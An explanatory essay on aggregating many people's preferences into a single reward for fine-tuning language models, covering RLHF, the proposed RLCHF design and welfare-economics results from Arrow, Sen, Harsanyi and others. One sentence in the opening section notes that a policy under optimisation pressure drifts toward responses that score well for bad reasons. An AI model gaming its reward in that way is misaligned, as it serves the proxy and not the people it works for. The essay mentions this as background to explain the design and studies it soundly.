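# Combining individual reward models into one reward for a whole population

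## How many simulated evaluators are turned into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI system to people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to continue text from the internet, but that training alone makes them poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how a large model with only this first training continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with calendar facts and scraps of web metadata. A model with further training names him, adds his dates in office and stops. RLHF is one part of that further training. The other main parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

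### Ordinary RLHF

A user gives a language model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. RLHF starts by asking people, here called evaluators, to read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Some versions ask for a ranking or a score instead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF uses such judgements because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write down what makes it acceptable.

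No collection of choices covers every prompt and response. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second neural network that gives any prompt and response a score r(x, y), including responses that no evaluator has read. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that an evaluator picks y over y′ at

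P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that an evaluator chooses either one is 50%. If one scores a point higher, its probability is 73%, and a two-point gap raises that to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible, and the loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number.

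In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy under enough pressure will drift towards responses that score well for bad reasons. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_base. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the policy π maximises, on average over prompts,

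E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A larger β weakens the penalty. At the exact optimum, each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(β·r(x, y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### Disagreement inside a pooled reward model

Fitting a single reward to pooled choices treats the evaluators as interchangeable. Suppose 100 of them compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 find the responses nearly equal and lean slightly towards A, or 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The training data do not record who made each choice, and the fit treats the 40 choices of B as noise around a shared opinion.

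The reinforcement learning step can then enlarge A's lead. If A and B are the only two options and start out equally probable, A makes up 60% of the optimal policy's responses at β = 1 and 98% at β = 10. The 60–40 split becomes near-unanimity because of a setting that is ostensibly there to control drift, not because anyone decided that it should.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled judgements combines them by an unstated rule that resembles the Borda count, a voting method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls this way of aggregating preferences "rather intransparent or flawed". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats the loss function as an implicit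 social choice rule. Pooling also hides whose preferences were included. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

Part of the explanation is that RLHF differs from an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a short, fixed list of candidates and a full ballot from every voter. In RLHF the options are endless, each evaluator sees a small fraction of them, and the resulting reward has to score responses that did not exist when people gave their judgements. Researchers have therefore put nearly all their effort into generalising to new responses and very little into merging conflicting judgements. Any replacement for pooling has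 to do both, so the proposal below needs a predictive model of each person as well as a rule for merging.

### The proposal

Conitzer and colleagues wrote their position paper after a workshop on social choice and AI safety in Berkeley in December 2023. They use the name RLCHF (reinforcement learning from collective human feedback) for a family of designs that add an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. The design discussed here, "RLCHF using evaluator features and aggregated ratings", changes where the reward comes from but does not change the last step of RLHF.

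The starting point is a stakeholder population, meaning the people whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences should therefore ideally count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "stakeholders" for all affected actors, often the public at large, and adds that different groups may deserve different weights. Small children and animals also belong in the population if their interests count, though somebody else would have to speak for them, as Conitzer and colleagues remark in a footnote.

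Developers cannot ask everyone, so they collect judgements from some evaluators. With each judgement, they record a feature vector f, which lists facts about the evaluator. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, thought this would take little extra effort. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, he suggested adding a simple sign-in form to the page where evaluators already work.

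The first step is to train an individual preference model, ψ. It takes a prompt, a feature vector and a response, and it returns a predicted rating:

r_i = ψ(x, f_i, y).

Here r_i is the rating that a person i with features f_i would give to response y. One network predicts everyone's ratings, taking each person's features as input. It can predict different ratings from a 70-year-old Catholic farmer and a 25-year-old software engineer for the same answer about euthanasia, provided the training data contain a pattern linking such features to such ratings.

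The second step produces a large sample of feature vectors, f_1, …, f_N, that is representative of the stakeholder population. These need not describe the evaluators whose judgements trained ψ. If 80% of the evaluators were under 40 but only 45% of the population is, 45% of the sampled vectors can describe people under 40. A group's weight in the final reward can therefore be set separately from its share of the training data, whereas in a pooled model an over-represented group has more influence on the scores because it supplies more of the data.

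The third step merges the N predictions with a welfare function W, a formula that turns many people's ratings of one response into a single number:

ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)).

The result, ϱ, is the social rating. In the fourth step, it replaces r(x, y) in the ordinary RLHF objective, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

The paper requires the function W to be cardinal, meaning that it uses the size of the ratings and not just their order, but does not prescribe a formula. The mean, the product and the minimum are the familiar candidates. The choice can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose three simulated evaluators rate one response 9, 8 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first response has the higher mean (6 against 5.67), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 1). A developer who uses RLCHF has to pick one of these formulas and can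 publish the choice, together with the list of feature vectors. A critic could then recompute ϱ with a different formula or a different sample without asking any evaluator for new judgements. This seems to me the strongest argument for the design, but it holds only as far as the predictions from ψ can be trusted.

### Feedback in words

Ratings and pairwise choices are narrow ways to express an opinion. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable for training. A free text box meets the first two conditions and, with the methods of 2024, failed the third. Their remedy is an optional earlier model, φ, which they call an evaluation interpretation model. It reads the prompt x, the set of available responses 𝒴, the evaluator's features f_i, the evaluator's comments e and one particular response y, and it returns a number:

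r = φ(x, 𝒴, f_i, e, y).

If an evaluator writes that the second answer is accurate but condescending and the third is useless, φ might derive a 6 for the second answer and a 1 for the third. The comments can also contain approvals, partial rankings or vague scores such as "between 7 and 9", because φ would start as a language model that can already interpret such text and would need fine-tuning only to convert it into numbers.

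The outputs of φ then serve as training data for ψ. One set of comments on four responses yields four examples, each with the prompt, the features and a response as input and the number from φ as the target. The comments are left out because ψ must later rate responses that nobody has commented on, for people who never took part. In this two-stage design, ψ learns any mistake by φ as if it were a real preference. If φ scores polite understatement as lukewarm approval, ψ will also predict lukewarm approval for every simulated person who resembles the polite evaluators.

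### What happens without the features

Take f out of the training data and the whole construction falls back into ordinary RLHF. The model becomes ψ(x, y), with nothing to distinguish one evaluator from another, and it has to fit all their conflicting judgements with one score per response. Conitzer and colleagues observe that this is just the preference model already in use. The welfare function cannot rescue it. All N predictions for a response are now the same number, and the mean of N copies of a number is that number, as is the minimum. (The plain product gives its Nth power, which stretches the scale but keeps the order as long as ratings are positive.)

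A weaker version of this failure can occur even when the features are kept. If they contain little information about what people prefer, the output of a well-fitted ψ will barely depend on them. The N simulated evaluators will then give nearly identical ratings, although from the outside the system will still appear to consult thousands of people. Choosing between the mean and the minimum will make little difference, however carefully the developers drew the sample.

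### Related designs in the same paper

The paper's other form of RLCHF needs neither features nor simulated people. For each prompt, a jury of evaluators ranks the responses. A voting rule merges their rankings into one collective ranking, and the developers train an ordinary reward model on that. The choice of rule can still change the winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options: 4 rank them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count, which awards points for each position, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs puts B first. *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)*, a one-slide sketch by Heitzig, another of the paper's co-authors, describes a design similar to the jury. Every evaluator assesses every response, and an online voting tool,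 vodle, converts the assessments into collectively desirable probabilities for the responses.

Juries don't require knowing whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. But they need several people for every prompt, and each group's weight depends on who happens to be on the jury.

Two further designs keep ψ and the sample of feature vectors but don't use a social rating. In one, the N simulated evaluators vote on a set of responses, and the language model learns to imitate the winner, without reinforcement learning. A variant picks several winners and combines them into a list of typical answers to the question. The other design skips fine-tuning. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, simulates a vote among N evaluators and returns the winner.

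### Computing cost

An ordinary reward model makes one prediction per response, while RLCHF makes N, one for each feature vector in the sample. If a training step scores 500 responses and the sample contains 1,000 feature vectors, the reward takes 500,000 predictions instead of 500. The added computation is a bigger problem for the live vote, which needs N predictions for each candidate response every time a user sends a prompt. Conitzer and colleagues do not discuss this computation, but it does not look prohibitive.

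Most of a reward model's computation goes into processing the prompt and the response, and the final layer that produces the score is tiny. The language model could therefore process the text once, and a small network could then add each person's features and run N times, once per person. This is harder when long written descriptions of people replace the features. But language models process text from left to right, so if the description comes after the prompt and the response, the system can store its computation for those and reuse it for all N people.

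Work on personalised models points to a cheaper structure still. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each user's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared components and infer the weights from a handful of that user's preferences. Applied to ψ, with weights that depend on the features, this gives

ψ(x, f, y) = w_1(f)·h_1(x, y) + … + w_K(f)·h_K(x, y).

The K component scores h_1, …, h_K only have to be computed once per response, and each additional person then requires K multiplications. If W is the mean, a developer can average the weights over the sample in advance, so the computation per response no longer depends on N. The minimum and the product still require all N totals. A developer could also compute ϱ for many responses, train one conventional reward model to reproduce those values, and use that model in the reinforcement learning step, though this adds another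 approximation.

### Status and assumptions

Conitzer and colleagues only sketched this approach and reported no experiments. They did not train φ or ψ, or compare a policy trained on ϱ with one trained on a pooled reward. Methods used in practice have not clearly adopted the approach. Bachmann and colleagues still describe some fine-tuning methods that draw on stakeholders' values as collecting and merging preferences in simple, ad hoc ways.

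Whether the sketch could work depends on four assumptions.

1. Ratings can be compared across people. Any W that adds ratings or looks for the lowest one sets one person's numbers against another's. The Bradley–Terry model gives no help here, because it leaves the zero point of each person's scale open. Add 5 to all of one person's ratings and every predicted choice stays the same, yet somebody else may now be the worst off.

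2. People's choices reveal those ratings. Evaluators mostly say which response they prefer, while W needs to know by how much. They may also answer strategically. In an example from the paper, an evaluator who would honestly give a response 3 expects two others to give it 6, and reports 0 instead. The mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that evaluator wanted. (The median would have stayed at 6.)

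3. Features predict ratings. Knowing someone's age, country, survey answers or written opinions has to improve the prediction of how that person would rate a response, including a response unlike those in the training data. The authors themselves express only a hope that ψ could simulate any evaluator, and only for evaluators, prompts and responses from the same distribution as the training data. This limits how far a corrected sample can make up for a skewed group of evaluators: giving rural pensioners their proper share of the N places does little good if ψ has seen the judgements of three of them.

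4. The sample represents the stakeholders. The vectors f_1, …, f_N have to match the population in the combinations of features that matter for preferences, and not merely in the share of each age group or country taken separately. Someone also has to decide who the stakeholders are, and no sampling method settles that.

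## Welfare functions and the comparisons between people they require

Most formulas for the welfare function W make sense only if one person's ratings can be compared with another's in a particular way. Economists worked out which comparisons each formula needs, mainly between 1950 and 1980. They wrote about utility, a number for how good a state of society is for a person. RLCHF instead uses a predicted rating of how good that person considers a response, but the mathematics is the same.

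Suppose that 60% of a population are type A, 30% are type B and 10% are type C, and that everyone within a type gives the same ratings. A prompt has three possible responses, whose ratings from A, B and C are y1 = (9, 4, 1), y2 = (7, 6, 3) and y3 = (5, 5, 5). The mean is highest for y1, at 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.7. The geometric mean, which is 9^0.6 × 4^0.3 × 1^0.1 for y1, ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product and is highest for y2. The minimum is highest for y3.

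Type C's ratings can change without any change in what C wants. In the second row of this table, C multiplies each original rating by 10. In the third, C adds 10 to each original rating.

| C's ratings of y1, y2, y3 | Mean picks | Geometric mean picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | y1 (6.70) | y2 (6.14) | y3 (5) |
| 10, 30, 50 | y3 (9.50) | y2 (7.73) | y2 (6) |
| 11, 13, 15 | y1 (7.70) | y1 (7.20) | y2 (6) |

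In every row, C likes y3 best, y1 least, and y2 exactly halfway between, yet the winner under each formula changes at least once. If the size of C's numbers reflects only C's habit in scoring, a developer who uses the mean lets that habit determine which response wins.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Keeping only each person's ranking and discarding the numbers does not solve the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four conditions, which Roberts (2006) restates in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The rule must give a complete and consistent ranking whatever people prefer. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking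 must agree (the Pareto condition). There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's. Majority voting fails the first condition. If three people rank three options pqr, qrp and rpq, then two prefer p to q, two prefer q to r, and two prefer r to p.

Voting rules such as the Borda count avoid dictatorship by giving up independence, and Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson for rankings. RLCHF with a social rating cannot easily give up independence, because its reward for y depends only on the predicted ratings of y. The presence of y3 therefore cannot affect whether y1 or y2 gets the higher reward.

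Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) extended Arrow's framework to include numerical ratings and showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if the ratings can't be compared between people. Suppose each person's ratings are cardinal, so that the relative sizes of the gaps between them mean something, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Then C's rating r carries the same information as a + b·r, for any a and any positive b. If C rates y1 at 1 and y2 at 3, setting a = −50 and b = 50 turns these ratings into 0 and 100, while other values of a and b make them nearly equal. Two ratings therefore show only which response C prefers. A third rating would give a measure of how strong that preference is. If C rates y3 at 5, for example, the step from y1 to y2 equals the step from y2 to y3 on every permitted scale. But under Arrow's independence condition, the group's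 ranking of y1 and y2 can't depend on how anyone rates y3.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state this as a theorem and credit the argument to Sen: given independence, cardinal ratings that nobody can compare across people are worth no more than rankings. Arrow's conclusion then returns, and only dictatorships remain.

Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best does not solve the problem, because the ranking of two responses can then depend on which others are included. In the example, the mean rescaled ratings are 0.60 for y1, 0.65 for y2 and 0.25 for y3, so y2 wins. Removing y3, the lowest-scoring response, and rescaling again puts y1 ahead of y2 by 0.60 to 0.40. Since a language model has no fixed list of responses, the reward would depend on which ones the developer happened to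 use for the rescaling.

### What each kind of comparison permits

d'Aspremont and Gevers describe the available information by listing the changes to people's ratings that must leave the social ranking alone. The more changes a rule has to withstand, the less it can draw on. In the table, a and b are constants, b is positive, and a subscript i means that the constant may differ from person to person.

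| What is comparable between people | Changes that must not matter | Rules that withstand them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r_i → a_i + b_i·r_i | dictatorship |
| Differences | r_i → a_i + b·r_i | sum, mean |
| Levels | r_i → g(r_i), with one increasing function g for everyone | minimum, leximin |
| Levels and differences | r_i → a + b·r_i | mean, minimum, leximin |
| Nothing, but each person has a fixed zero | r_i → b_i·r_i | Nash product |

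Comparable differences let us say that A gains more than B loses when y1 is chosen instead of y3, but not that A is better off than B. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted a result of John Milnor to prove that, under these conditions, the sum is the only rule that also satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Strong Pareto ranks one option above another if the first is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity requires that the social ranking stay the same when people swap places.

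An example with two people shows why. The ratings (9, 1) and (4, 6) have equal sums. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 from all of the first person's ratings doesn't change how the pairs rank. The pairs become (6, 1) and (1, 6), which differ only in who gets which rating, so anonymity makes them equally good. The original pairs must therefore be equally good. If the second person's rating in the first original pair rises from 1 to 2, strong Pareto makes that pair better. Only the sum fits both results. For a population of fixed size, the sum and the mean rank responses identically, as Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

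If only levels are comparable, we can say that C is worse off under y1 than A is under y3, but the size of a gain has no meaning. Replacing every rating in the example with its logarithm preserves the order of all levels across all people, so y3 still has the highest minimum. But the option with the highest mean changes from y1 to y2, because the mean of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Choosing by the mean therefore requires information that level comparisons do not contain.

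The argument from comparing welfare levels to maximizing the minimum starts with conflicts between two people. Suppose everyone else is indifferent between two responses, and one of the two who disagree is worse off under both. A rule that cannot measure gains cannot take into account whether the worse-off person gains a lot or a little. d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that people who are indifferent among all options have no influence, and show that the rule must then either always favor the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favor the better-off one. Hardly anyone would defend always favoring the better-off person. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) extends the argument to a whole population by showing that if the choice is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, it is equitable in the same sense in general.

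The resulting rule is leximin. It compares the worst-off person under each response, and if those ratings tie, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. The plain minimum ranks (5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 5) equally, while leximin ranks the second higher. d'Aspremont and Gevers call leximin a dictatorship of a rank instead of a named person, because the worst-off person prevails even against everybody else together. In the example, y3 wins even though 90% of the population prefer y2 to it, and it would still win if type C were one person in a million.

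Blackorby and Bossert (2004) note in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that leximin is not continuous, so tiny changes in ratings can reverse its ranking. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that is a single real number, and no formula that returns one can reproduce leximin's ranking for all possible ratings. A developer must therefore use the plain minimum or an approximation of leximin. But the minimum over thousands of simulated evaluators is a single prediction, quite possibly the one where ψ is most wrong, and adding evaluators can lower it but never raise it.

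The Nash product is another way to avoid Sen's result. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) assumes a special option, the origin, which is one of the worst states for everyone, and proves that the Nash function is the only one that meets its criteria of rationality. Measuring ratings from the origin gives each person a natural zero, and units can differ freely between people. Multiplying C's ratings by 10 multiplies the geometric mean of every response by the same factor, 10^0.1 or about 1.26, so the ranking stays the same. Adding 10 to C's ratings moves C's zero, which is why the winner changes in the third row of the first table.

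The origin gives each person the missing third measurement. Its position must be fixed, because a shared zero adds nothing if its position is arbitrary, as d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their first theorem.

A chatbot has no obvious origin. If an empty reply were the origin, many people would rate some responses below zero, because they would prefer silence to an insult or to dangerous medical advice. The product then stops making sense, since two negative ratings multiply to a positive number. A rating of exactly zero is also a problem because it lets a small group veto a response. If C, one tenth of the population, rated y1 at 0 instead of 1, the geometric mean of y1 would drop from 5.66 to 0.

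People who accept one kind of comparison may as well accept comparisons of both levels and differences, which d'Aspremont and Gevers consider the natural assumption once any comparison is allowed. This assumption permits both the mean and the minimum, so it doesn't settle which to use. Roberts shows another limit with a two-person example. Suppose the ratings (10, 10) are exactly as good as (8, 14). Stretching everyone's scale around 10 must not change the rule's rankings, so (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). A rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Nor can it treat a society where everyone is miserable differently from one where everyone thrives, because adding the same constant to all ratings must not change its rankings either. Rules that make such distinctions need a fixed zero that people share.

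### One formula with an adjustable aversion to inequality

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, which economists call isoelastic. With p_i for the share of the population that gives rating r_i, and all ratings positive,

W_α = (Σ p_i · r_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) if α ≠ 1, and W_1 = Π r_i^(p_i).

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use this formula with equal shares to merge predicted individual agreement into a group score. They say openly that they assume cardinal and comparable preferences for simplicity. (When they varied α, people's agreement ratings showed no reliable differences.)

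The parameter α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the exponents are 1 and the formula gives the mean. Near α = 1, r^(1−α) is close to 1 + (1−α)·ln r, so the average of these terms is close to 1 plus (1−α) times the mean logarithm. Raising that average to the power 1/(1−α) gives, in the limit, e to the power of the mean logarithm, which is the geometric mean. As α goes to infinity, the formula approaches the minimum. The exponent 1−α becomes a large negative number, so the lowest rating produces by far the largest term in the sum. The outer exponent then turns that term back into the lowest rating, and the share p_i drops out.

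The parameter α sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with a lower rating. A small gain for a person with rating r adds to W_α in proportion to r^(−α). At α = 0, equal gains count the same whoever receives them. At α = 1, a small gain for someone at 1 counts nine times as much as the same gain for someone at 9, and at α = 2 it counts 81 times as much. In the example, y1 wins when α is below about 0.53, y2 wins from there to about 4.75, and y3 wins above that. At α = 2, the scores of y1, y2 and y3 are 4.14, 5.92 and 5. Because y2 wins at both α = 1 and α = 3, a disagreement between those two values would not affect the choice here.

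The family is easy to program, but the cases between its two extremes need a fixed zero, and all of them except α = 1 also need a common unit. For α = 1, adding 10 to everybody's ratings, not only C's, changes the response with the highest geometric mean from y2 to y1, which scores 16.4 against 16.3. Blackorby and Bossert describe an alternative, the Kolm–Pollak rules, which rank responses by −Σ e^(−γ·r_i), where γ is positive and corresponds to α. Adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change that ranking, but multiplying every rating by a constant may, so the size of the unit has to be fixed. With either family, a developer who wants a compromise between the mean and the minimum has to fix the zero or the size of the unit, which level and difference comparisons leave open.

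### Harsanyi's argument for the mean

John Harsanyi also arrived at the mean, but he started from choices under risk. His 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by noting that economists had abandoned the plain sum of utilities. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with any function of economic and social variables that suited one's ethical judgements. RLCHF leaves developers in a similar position because it prescribes no formula. Harsanyi wanted to show that reasonable premises rule out nearly every formula.

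He built on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect how differences between the numbers compare. If C's ratings are numbers of this kind, C is indifferent between y2 for certain and a coin toss between y1 and y3, because (1 + 5)/2 = 3. C's choices therefore give meaning to the claim that y2 lies halfway between the other two.

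Harsanyi sketched the Impartial Observer Theorem in 1953. It is one of two theorems that Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*. An observer ranks options for society while imagining an equal chance of becoming any member of it. In the example, the observer has a 60% chance of being type A, 30% of being B and 10% of being C, so y1 has an expected rating of 6.7. An observer who maximises expected utility therefore ranks options by the population mean.

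The Social Aggregation Theorem, from the 1955 article, needs no imaginary observer. It assumes that every individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the social preferences do too, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is (Pareto indifference). As Mongin (1994) states the result, social utility must then take the form

u = Σ a_i·u_i + b.

Pareto indifference implies that the social value of a lottery can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, its social value is the average of the two lotteries' social values, and each person's expected utility is the average of what they would get from the two lotteries. The function from individual utilities to social value must therefore preserve averages, which means it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

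Maximising the expected product of utilities violates Pareto indifference. If a coin toss gives two people either (9, 1) or (1, 9), each expects 5 and is indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5). A society that maximises the expected product values the toss at 9 and the certain outcome at 25, so it strictly prefers the certain outcome although neither person does. Under the sum, both are worth 10. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* presents the Pareto premise for lotteries as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on how individuals evaluate their prospects. Critics who think (5, 5) is fairer than the coin toss reject either this premise or the axioms for society.

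### Objections to the mean and the replies

Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but dispute its interpretation. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, summarises their view as being that Harsanyi has perhaps shown that overall good is a linear sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but has not connected those utilities with well-being.

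The three-response example shows the gap. Suppose the ratings measure well-being, and everyone is so averse to risk that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the logarithm of their well-being. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the best response is then the one with the largest sum of logarithms, which is y2, while y1 has the largest sum of well-being. A defender of the theorem can reply that nobody has an independent measure of well-being, and that "twice as much" well-being has a clear meaning only in terms of choices under risk. That reply is hard to refute, but it makes the theorem as much a proposal about how to define well-being as a discovery about how to add it up. The objection is stronger for RLCHF, because evaluators seldom choose between lotteries, and the numbers they enter may measure neither well-being nor von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

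Arrow and John Rawls raised a related objection, that such utilities only express attitudes to gambling and have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies in his encyclopedia entry that differences between these utilities have a direct behavioural meaning, and that once the theory of risk uses them, ethics can use them too. This reply shows that the utilities are well defined, but it does not settle whether a timid person's caution should reduce that person's claim on society.

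Another worry is that the weights a_i can change when preferences change, because Harsanyi's theorem takes one fixed set of preferences. A rule with such weights is hardly utilitarian. Mongin proves a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utility functions at once. He argues that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections, though he leaves several questions of interpretation open.

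Rawls also attacked the mean for ignoring distribution. Maximising the mean selects y1, which leaves C at 1, and it would still select y1 if the points C lost went to people who already had the most. The standard answer in welfare economics is that an extra pound matters less to a rich person, so maximising total utility already favours equal incomes. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept this for income but still fault the sum for completely ignoring how utility itself is distributed. The standard answer does not apply to chatbot responses, because the ratings are supposed to include all such effects already.

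Rawls's alternative is to make the position of the worst-off as good as possible. Harsanyi notes that in later work Rawls identified the worst-off by their share of "primary goods" rather than by utility. Applied to ratings, Rawls's principle requires 90% of the population to accept y3 over y2 for the sake of the other 10%. Whether that is reasonable depends a great deal on what the ratings describe. The minimum is a bad rule if a 3 from type C means that the response is a bit dry, but many people would want the minimum, or at least a high α, if it means that the response humiliates them.

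### Whether anyone can make the comparisons

Welfare functions that rely on comparing people's utilities are useless if such comparisons have no meaning, as Lionel Robbins and many later economists believed. Harsanyi replies that people already make these comparisons in everyday life. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert is comparing differences in utility, and can do so well or badly.

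His theoretical account resembles RLCHF to a surprising degree. Harsanyi writes the utility of person i in position A_i as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i),

where R_i lists the psychological characteristics that explain why people differ and V is one function for everyone. Put a prompt and a response in place of the position, and a feature vector in place of R_i, and the result has the form of the individual preference model, ψ(x, f_i, y). On this view, comparing people means applying one set of psychological laws to different characteristics.

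However, f_i contains only what a sign-in form asked for, whereas Harsanyi's R_i contains everything that makes people's utilities differ. More importantly, V by assumption gives utilities on a common scale. A model trained on choices has no such scale, because choices don't determine each person's zero and fix a unit only through assumptions about random error. Passing everybody's features through one network produces numbers of the same type, but doesn't guarantee that C's 5 and A's 5 describe equal satisfaction. Harsanyi himself expects significant errors when people judge those from a very different culture, and he doubts that an outsider can tell whether admirers of esoteric abstract art enjoy it or deceive themselves. He adds that few political decisions depend on such cases, but questions of taste and culture are rather common with chatbots.

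One could look for a natural common unit instead. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Treating these increments as equal across people would make differences in happiness comparable, but it would also give more influence to people who notice smaller changes, which a critic may find arbitrary.

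Reasonable people may disagree about the right conversion too. If half the population think that C's ratings understate how strongly C feels, and the other half think they overstate it, combining these views is itself a social choice problem. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, shows that under mild conditions this problem has no satisfactory solution when the comparisons cover only levels and differences, because one person's view of the conversion must prevail. With ratio scales, a multiplicative formula can combine the views.

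Still, Roberts's 2006 essay leaves some room for a method like RLCHF, because he distinguishes meaningless information from information that is meaningful but unavailable. He argues that there are ways to estimate the richer comparisons when the information is only unavailable. A developer who takes that position has to explain what evidence would show that an estimate of C's scale is wrong.

### Unequal weights

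Every person counts once, so type A, with 60% of the population, counts for more than the types with 30% and 10% only because it has more members. Anonymity rules out counting one person's ratings for more than another's. It is a separate premise that a developer may drop. Without it, comparable differences allow any weighted sum, as Roberts notes. Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights a_i either, as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out in an appendix on equality. The post adds that one can assume equality, although Harsanyi thought that rational impersonal preferences already lead to the arithmetic mean.

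In a sum of ratings, changing a person's weight has the same effect as changing the unit of their ratings. Multiplying C's ratings by 10 is equivalent to counting every person of type C ten times, which would give a tenth of the population more than half of the total weight. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes a common unit. In the original example, each person of type C would need more than 3 times the weight of anyone else for y2 to have a higher mean than y1, and more than 7.5 times for y3 to have the highest mean.

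To give type C more weight in the Nash product, the developer has to raise the exponent on C's ratings, because multiplying those ratings by a constant does not change which response wins. The exponent would have to rise from 0.1 to just over 0.5 before y3 won. The minimum cannot give a type more weight unless the developer changes the ratings themselves.

Expertise is the most common reason for unequal weights. Conitzer and colleagues mention that a developer might favour evaluators who are more experienced or more highly rated, and might discount those whose opinions derive from someone else's and so add little independent information. They leave open whether democratic norms for voting should apply to AI. For questions with a right answer, they point to the weighted majority rule of Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. If evaluators err independently and the two possible answers are equally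 likely beforehand, the best weight for someone who is right with probability q is proportional to ln(q/(1 − q)). An evaluator who is right 90% of the time then gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. This justifies giving pharmacists more weight on whether a stated dose is safe, but not on how blunt the answer should be, because a rating of bluntness reports what the rater wants, and nobody else is better placed to know that. A single rating usually mixes accuracy with preference, so expertise weights would need separate ratings for accuracy and for everything else.

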